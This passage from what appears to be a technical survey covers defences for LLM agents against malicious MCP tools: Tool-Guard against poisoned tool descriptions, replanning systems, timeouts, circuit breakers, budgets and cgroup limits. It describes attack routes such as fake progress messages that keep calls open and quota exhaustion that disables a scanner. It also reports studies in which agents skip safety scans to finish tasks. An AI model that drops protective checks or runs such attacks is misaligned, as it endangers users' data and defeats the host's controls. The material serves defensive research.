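Tool-Guard starts with all the tools in one list. Before the agent makes a call, an LLM checks whether the call fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a second list and plans the step again, at most twice for the same call. The planner then considers each list separately, so descriptions in one can't influence how it uses the tools in the other. The moved tool is usually a benign one that the attacker wants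 to misuse, and the agent can still use it for legitimate work.

The researchers poisoned about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work. With GPT-4o as the planner, Tool-Guard cut the attack's success rate from 43.30% to 2.06%. When there was no attack, it lowered task completion from 76.29% to 72.16%. In separate measurements with GPT-4o mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

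Moving tools to a second list improved availability more than blocking bad calls alone. When Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the second list, GPT-4o completed 26.80% of tasks under attack, compared with 58.76% for the full system. The attack success rate was equally low in both versions.

But an agent can fail its tasks even when the attack success rate is low. On tasks that used the workplace chat program Slack, Tool-Guard reduced the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 95.2% to zero. Gemini completed none of those tasks under attack, with or without Tool-Guard, though it completed 61.9% with Tool-Guard when no descriptions were poisoned. Across all tasks, Tool-Guard raised completion under attack for two of the five models and lowered it for the other three.

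Shi and colleagues tested attacks that add harmful actions, such as sending money to a stranger, but not attacks meant to stall a task. Tool-Guard would probably not stop QuickRide's warning. The planner still reads the results of earlier calls, and Tool-Guard checks only proposed tool calls. If the planner rejects every tool as unsuitable because of the warning, there is no call to check and the task ends.

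### Changing the plan without reading the tool's explanation

A fixed plan can't deal with surprises, but a planner that reads a tool's explanation of what went wrong can be misled by it. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a later system from some of ACE's designers, is designed to avoid both problems. It coordinates several agents, each with its own tools, and assumes that any of them may be malicious.

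When an agent fails at its part of a task, it has to choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "access denied", "information not found" or "input missing", and can't explain the failure to the planner in its own words. If the agent doesn't respond before a timeout, the system records that instead. The planner can then repeat the step, give it to another agent, or add, remove or change later steps. It can't change completed work, and each new plan has to follow the same rules about permissions and data as the original.

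For example, if one agent can't open a file in an unfamiliar format, the planner might add a step for another agent to convert it. ACE's plan could include this step only if the abstract planner had predicted the problem.

Kaer also limits the number of repairs per task, which prevents endless replanning. A malicious agent could presumably exhaust these repairs by reporting repeated failures, ending the task without a result. The planner's best protection is to give the work to a different agent, if there is one.

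Mallick and colleagues created 14 tasks that each contain an obstacle the request doesn't mention. One is a build with a chain of hidden errors. They compared Kaer with ControlValve, which decides before the task starts which agents may run and in what order. With honest agents, Kaer completed 64.3% of the tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and ControlValve completed 54.3%. On GPT-5.6 Terra, Kaer completed 65.7% and ControlValve completed 34.3%. This suggests that being able to change the plan helps considerably on such tasks, although they were chosen because they require replanning, which favours a system built for it.

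Kaer also blocked more attacks than ControlValve, 92.3% versus 69.8% on Sol and 88.0% versus 80.4% on Terra. These scores combine attacks on availability with data theft and harmful changes to the plan, and a blocked attack doesn't mean that the user's task was completed.

Flexibility has its own risks even when the planner reads no hostile text. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) considers an agent that has to scan files before uploading them. An attacker uses up the scanner's shared quota, so the scan fails while the upload service still works. An agent that tries only to finish the task might upload the files unscanned. The paper's goal is for the agent to finish if a legitimate equivalent route exists, such as another approved scanner, and to stop if no safe route remains.

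Researchers could test ACE by the same standard. They could install two equivalent tools, make one silent, faulty or misleading, and count how often the user still gets a correct result from the other.

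## Time limits, quotas and separate processes

Even if no tool can rewrite an agent's plan, the plan hangs if a tool never answers, so ACE's orchestrator stops tools that run too long. Any host can set such limits, and they work even if the host doesn't recognise an attack. A host that waits at most 60 seconds for a forecast stops waiting whether the supplier is malicious, careless or offline. But each limit bounds only one quantity, and a tool can stay within it while wasting another.

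| Limit | What it bounds | What a tool can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a call | The wait for one result | Answer just in time, on every call |
| Deadline for a task | The total time | Use all of it, so that the task fails |
| Cap on calls or steps | The length of the run | Make each step slow, or use up the steps that other tools need |
| Cap on result size | The text that one call adds to the context | Return many results just under the cap, or one short harmful message |
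| Token budget | What the model reads and writes | Waste time or processor power |
| Processor and memory limits | What a local tool takes from the machine | Do nothing for an hour, or return harmful text |

### How long to wait for one call

The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a page of the current specification, recommends that programs set a timeout for every request they send. When the time runs out, the sender should cancel the request and stop waiting. A client cancels a request to a web server by closing the connection that would have carried the answer, and a request to a local server by sending a short notice with the request's number. Because timeouts are only recommended, a host without any still conforms to the specification.

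A timeout lets the host stop waiting, but a local server may keep using the machine's processor. Under the protocol, a server should stop working on a cancelled request but may ignore the cancellation notice if it can't cancel the job. A malicious local server can ignore the notice even when it could cancel the job.

Some legitimate jobs take longer than any sensible timeout, so a server can send progress messages, and the host may restart the timeout each time one arrives. The rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026) make these messages easy to fake. The progress value must rise with every message, but the server decides how often to send one, may use fractions and doesn't have to give a total. If the host does restart the timeout, a server could keep it waiting by reporting ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on without ever reaching 1.

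If the timeout is 60 seconds and every progress message restarts it, a tool that sends one every 50 seconds can keep the call open forever. The specification therefore recommends a maximum that progress messages can't extend. With a maximum of 180 seconds, that tool wastes three minutes per call. A legitimate job that reports its progress can still run for three times the normal timeout.

### What Claude Code allows by default

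Claude Code has a timer for silence and another for the whole call. Anthropic documents these defaults for MCP tools:

| What Claude Code limits | Default |
|---|---|
| Total time for a call | About 28 hours |
| Time without a result or progress message | 5 minutes for most remote servers, 30 minutes for local ones |
| Time that a call can block the main conversation | 2 minutes, after which it continues in the background |
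| Size of a text result | 25,000 tokens or 50,000 characters |
| Size of one response from a web server | 16 MiB (about 17 million bytes) |

The total time limit is too long to give much protection. A local tool that sends a progress message every 20 minutes could hold a call open for more than a day. Users can set a shorter total limit for each server, and progress messages don't extend it.

Moving slow calls to the background protects an ordinary session better, because Claude can continue with steps that don't need the result. Unattended runs, such as overnight jobs, and calls by subagents (extra agents that Claude starts for part of a job) don't have this protection by default.

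Claude Code's support for the MCP extension for long jobs is in public beta. These jobs have no time limit by default once they are in the background, so if the forecast never arrives, the agent may never send the picnic email.

When a text result is too large, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives Claude the path. This is better than cutting the text, since Claude can read just the part it needs. But a tool's supplier can declare a higher limit for it, up to 500,000 characters, and the user's token setting doesn't override that limit for text. At roughly four characters per token, one call could add 125,000 tokens to the context. The exception exists for tools with legitimately long outputs, such as database schemas, but an attacker's tool can make the same declaration.

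### Deadlines and retries

A timeout on each call limits the total wait only if there is also a limit on the number of calls. Developers therefore nest these limits. *ToolMATH* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, allows 60 seconds per tool call, 120 seconds per question and, for two of its agent designs, 16 model steps. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, allows five minutes per request and between 3 and 20 tool calls, depending on the kind of task. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, kills the agent's container after 300 seconds.

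These settings show what researchers choose, but they aren't evidence that the choices work well, and some of them conflict. In *ToolMATH*, two hung calls use up all the time allowed for a question. *ClawEnvKit* lets a model call run for 120 seconds and retries it up to five times, which could take 12 minutes, although the whole task is limited to five.

Retries cause trouble because they multiply the timeout. If the timeout is *t* seconds and the host retries *r* times, a tool that never answers takes

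(*r* + 1)*t*

seconds, plus any pauses between attempts. Suppose that the picnic task has a deadline of 300 seconds, and the host allows the weather tool 60 seconds and three retries. If the tool is dead, the four attempts take 240 seconds, leaving one minute for the calendar, the email and all the model calls. The agent may miss the deadline even though only one tool is broken.

Retrying can also do harm outside the task, because a timeout doesn't show whether the call took effect. If the email tool sends the message and then fails to confirm it, a retry sends the message again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt so that the server carries out the request only once.

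*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models use these keys properly. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an extra, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. A host can avoid the problem by handling retries in ordinary code, which stores the key and isn't affected by how keys are described. If a tool doesn't support such keys, the host should check whether the action happened before retrying.

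### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a piece of host code that stops calling a tool after repeated failures. It works in three stages:

1. Normally the breaker is "closed". The host makes calls as usual and counts the failures.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker "opens". The host answers further calls to this tool with an immediate error, without contacting the tool.
3. After a waiting period, the host lets one trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes again. If it fails, the waiting period starts over.

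With a threshold of two failures, the dead weather tool takes 120 seconds instead of 240, and the rest of the picnic task gets 180 seconds instead of 60. The saving grows if the breaker stays open between tasks. Ten tasks that each need the weather tool would lose 2,400 seconds without a breaker, but 120 seconds with one, plus up to 60 for each trial call.

Some evidence suggests that retrying broken tools is often pointless. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of 1,774 MCP servers. GPT-4o classified the faults described in them. The discussions included 1,217 reports of calls that never returned and 233 of delayed ones. Of the faults used to build the paper's test, 91.3% were permanent, meaning that they recurred on every call until somebody fixed them, and less than 1%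 were brief faults that cleared up by themselves. The real share of brief faults must be higher, because people rarely report outages that end quickly.

*ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent, describes how retrying after a lasting fault, such as a missing file, uses up the agent's budget without giving the model new evidence. The accumulated timeouts can also lead the model to write a poorly checked answer.

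Claude Code handles lost connections somewhat like a circuit breaker. When a remote server disconnects, Claude Code tries to reconnect up to five times, waiting one second at first and doubling the wait each time. In an unattended run, it then continues without that server's tools and may keep trying to reconnect in the background. This doesn't help if the server stays connected but fails every call.

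If a breaker counts only consecutive failures, an attacker can keep it from opening by making every second call succeed. Counting the failures among the last ten calls is safer. A slow success should also count as a failure, or the tool can take 59 seconds every time without opening the breaker. Because the breaker reacts only to failures, a tool that quickly returns a false forecast will never open it.

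The host also has to define failure carefully. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents and found that between 85% and 97% of tasks, depending on the model, contained at least three consecutive runs of the same test command. A programmer's tests often fail several times before the code is right. A circuit breaker that treated each failed test as a broken tool would cut the agent off from the command line in the middle of useful work.

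### Finishing on time with a worse answer

When a limit or breaker ends the wait for a result, the agent still doesn't have the result. Iannillo and colleagues showed how much this can matter by routing agents' calls to their MCP servers through a program that delayed calls, left them hanging, returned errors or corrupted the results, in proportions taken from the reported faults. Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, worked on 25 tasks in three agent programs. Each run was limited to 3,000 seconds and to 25 or 40 steps.

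With faults, 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and program, compared with 95% to 100% without. But the average score for completing the task, as judged by another model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Even among tasks that the agent finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one.

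Since all the runs had the same kind of limits, the experiment can't show how much the limits helped. It also tested ordinary faults rather than attacks, and only about a tenth of the faults were hangs or delays. It does show that the share of runs that end normally is a poor measure of availability, so anyone who tests a new timeout should also check whether the answers are still correct.

### One budget or several

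A single budget for the whole task limits what the user spends, but one tool can still use up the tokens that the others need. Suppose the picnic task has a budget of 60,000 tokens, and everything except the forecast needs 15,000. A weather tool that keeps requesting more input can use up all 60,000, and the agent never sends the email. If the host limits the weather tool to 30,000, the agent loses the forecast but still has 30,000 tokens, twice what it needs to finish the rest of the task and email the team.

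To enforce such a budget, the host has to work out which tokens belong to which tool. The formula for the picnic task already splits the reading by call. If tool *j* has a definition of length *D*ⱼ, then over *n* model calls it accounts for

*nD*ⱼ + Σ (*n* − *k*)(*a*ₖ + *r*ₖ)

tokens of the model's reading, where the sum runs over only the calls to tool *j*. As before, *a*ₖ is the length of the call and *r*ₖ the length of its result.

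A simple budget that only stops further calls does not cap a tool's token use, because the model rereads the tool's earlier results at every later step. A forecast of 5,000 tokens adds another 100,000 if the agent goes on for 20 more steps. When a tool reaches its limit, the host should therefore also shorten the tool's old results or move them to a file.

The host can divide time in the same way. With a deadline of 300 seconds, it could reserve 60 for the calendar, 60 for the email and 30 for the final answer. The weather tool could then use at most 150 seconds, however many times the host retried it.

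Fixed shares waste whatever a tool doesn't use, and it's hard to choose them before the agent knows what the task involves. A reasonable compromise is to reserve a small minimum for each necessary step and share the rest. Budgets should also be set per supplier rather than per tool, because otherwise a supplier could get ten budgets by offering ten tools.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes an agent whose budget is divided by activity, with separate allowances for retrying, replanning, switching tools, moving to a stronger model, time and cost. This keeps the agent from using its whole budget on retries. But one tool that failed in several ways could presumably exhaust all six, leaving nothing for a later fault in another tool.

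### Processor and memory

A timeout doesn't stop a local tool from filling the computer's memory, so the operating system needs to enforce its own limits. Linux does this with control groups, sets of processes that share an allowance of memory and processor time. Linux slows down a group that exceeds its soft memory limit and may kill one of its processes if the group reaches its hard limit. Containers use control groups to limit the programs inside them.

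Setting the right memory limit is hard because an agent's memory use changes quickly. Zheng and colleagues measured 144 software tasks that Claude Code carried out in containers, using two models. The agent program needed about 185 MB of memory. Tool calls such as test runs pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB.

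A hard limit at the peak therefore reserves memory that the agent almost never uses. Zheng and colleagues put the waste at over 90%. A limit near the average makes the system kill legitimate work during a burst, and if the agent runs in the same container, it can lose its context too. Memory use also builds up when an agent repeats a command, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for the fifth.

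*AgentCgroup* instead gives each tool call its own control group. The agent estimates the resources a call will need, and the system slows down a call that uses too much and tells the agent, which can then try a different approach. In a preliminary test with several agents competing for memory, this reduced the 95th-percentile delay of high-priority work by 29%. This is useful for honest programs, but the test didn't include programs designed to take as much memory as they could.

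Limits this precise are hard to apply. *TideSand* (2026), a later system for running many agents on one machine, includes a version of *AgentCgroup* for comparison. *TideSand*'s containers couldn't create a group for each call, so this version applied its limits to an agent's whole container.

That version also sorts calls by type. File tools and simple commands get a small allowance, package downloads get a medium one, and everything else gets the largest. If a call in the largest class runs short of memory, the system restricts the containers in the smallest class to protect it, and may briefly freeze them. This makes sense if large calls are important, but an unknown third-party tool would also fall into the largest class, and a malicious one could use the rule to slow down other agents.

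Stopping a tool completely can also be difficult. When Claude Code disconnects a local server on macOS or Linux, it signals the process to exit and forces it to stop about half a second later, but a helper program that the server started might keep running. Linux can avoid this by killing every process in a control group at once, including those just starting.

None of these limits prevents the kind of file encryption that Hu and colleagues built, because encrypting a small password file takes little memory or processor time. The container has to block the tool from accessing files it doesn't need.

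### Who should enforce each limit

A malicious server won't enforce limits on itself, so another part of the system has to. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides MCP systems into six layers: the model provider, the host, the client software, the server, the network and the registries that distribute tools. Its general rule is to put the primary defence against an attack at the earliest point where somebody has both the information and the authority to prevent it. A secondary defence contains the damage if the primary one fails.

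They give the host responsibility for resource boundaries and for coordinating tools, since it can see the tool definitions, the intended action and the state of the system. Their scheme has no separate layer for the operating system, but the same rule can be extended to it:

| Limit | Primary enforcement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a call | Client software in the host | The host's deadline for the task |
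| Deadline, steps and circuit breaker | Host | A separate program that can stop the host |
| Tokens for each supplier | Host | The model provider's spending limit |
| Result size | Client software, while it receives the data | The host, before it adds the text to the context |
| Processor, memory and files | Operating system, with limits set by the host | A separate machine for untrusted tools |

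The host has to enforce token budgets itself, because the model provider sees one bill and doesn't know which supplier's tool caused it. However, the host can't limit processor use by itself, because a busy tool may slow down the code that is supposed to stop it.

Honest servers also need their own limits. A weather service should stop working on cancelled requests and limit how many requests each customer can send. Otherwise, one customer's runaway agent could make it unavailable to everyone else. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host, the network and the supply chain. The gap in the host is a problem for availability because most of the limits in the table belong there.

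### Honest work that runs out of time

Any limit that stops a malicious tool can also stop a harmless one. The median task that Zheng and colleagues measured took 8.1 minutes, so a five-minute deadline on the whole run would have ended more than half of the tasks. They also ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The same deadline would have stopped only the first run, although no tool was malicious or faulty.

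Developers can reduce these losses by timing normal runs first and setting the limit well above the usual time. For the three runs above, a ten-minute deadline would have let all of them finish and still ended a hang. The best limit also depends on the task, since a person waiting for a taxi fare can tolerate much less delay than a company running an overnight report.

*ClawEnvKit* gives a score of zero if it has to kill the container, but grades the work done so far if the agent's own loop runs out of time. A host for real users should likewise keep any finished work when time runs out, and should reserve enough time to report it.

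### When the agent finds a dangerous substitute

An agent that loses a tool may finish the task by skipping a safety check, such as scanning a file before uploading it. *The Detour Is the Danger* tested this with 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each required a protective step, such as backing up a file before editing it. The study ran seven models with no faults, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective tool.

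The agent dropped the protection and continued after a targeted fault in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). It did so in 9 of 247 runs with random faults (3.6%), partly because fewer of those runs encountered a fault. The agent still completed the user's task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that measured only completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

Agents also failed to maintain the protection in 33.5% of runs with no faults, so the faults weren't the only cause. Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults, while GPT-4.1 mini worked without it from the start in 25 of 36. Several of the seven models are from 2024 or 2025, so the overall rates may not apply to current models.

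Some models dropped the protection more often after repeated failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the tool failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern. A clearer error message helped only slightly. Agents continued without protection about 30% of the time when the message reported an explicit failure, and slightly more often when it gave the status as unknown.

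These tests used failing tools rather than circuit breakers, but an open breaker has much the same effect, because the agent gets an error where it expected a safety check. The host may even cut off a scanner that isn't at fault if an attacker has used up the scanner's shared quota.

The paper's defence, ARGUS, attaches the safety requirement to the action rather than to a particular tool. Before an upload, the host checks for evidence that an approved scanner has examined this exact version of the file and that the user has authorised the destination. The agent can use any tools to get that evidence, but it can't upload the file without it.

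ARGUS prevented every loss of protection in 576 scheduled runs, while 97 losses occurred in the 288 runs without it. But blocking the unsafe action often left the task unfinished. When the protective tool failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone. GPT-4o mini safely completed 21 of 33 when the host also explained which conditions were missing and how to meet them. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents had the same tools in both versions, so the improvement came from the explanations.

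A host with circuit breakers can apply the same idea. If it cuts off a scanner, it should also block uploads that need a scan and tell the agent which other scanners are acceptable.
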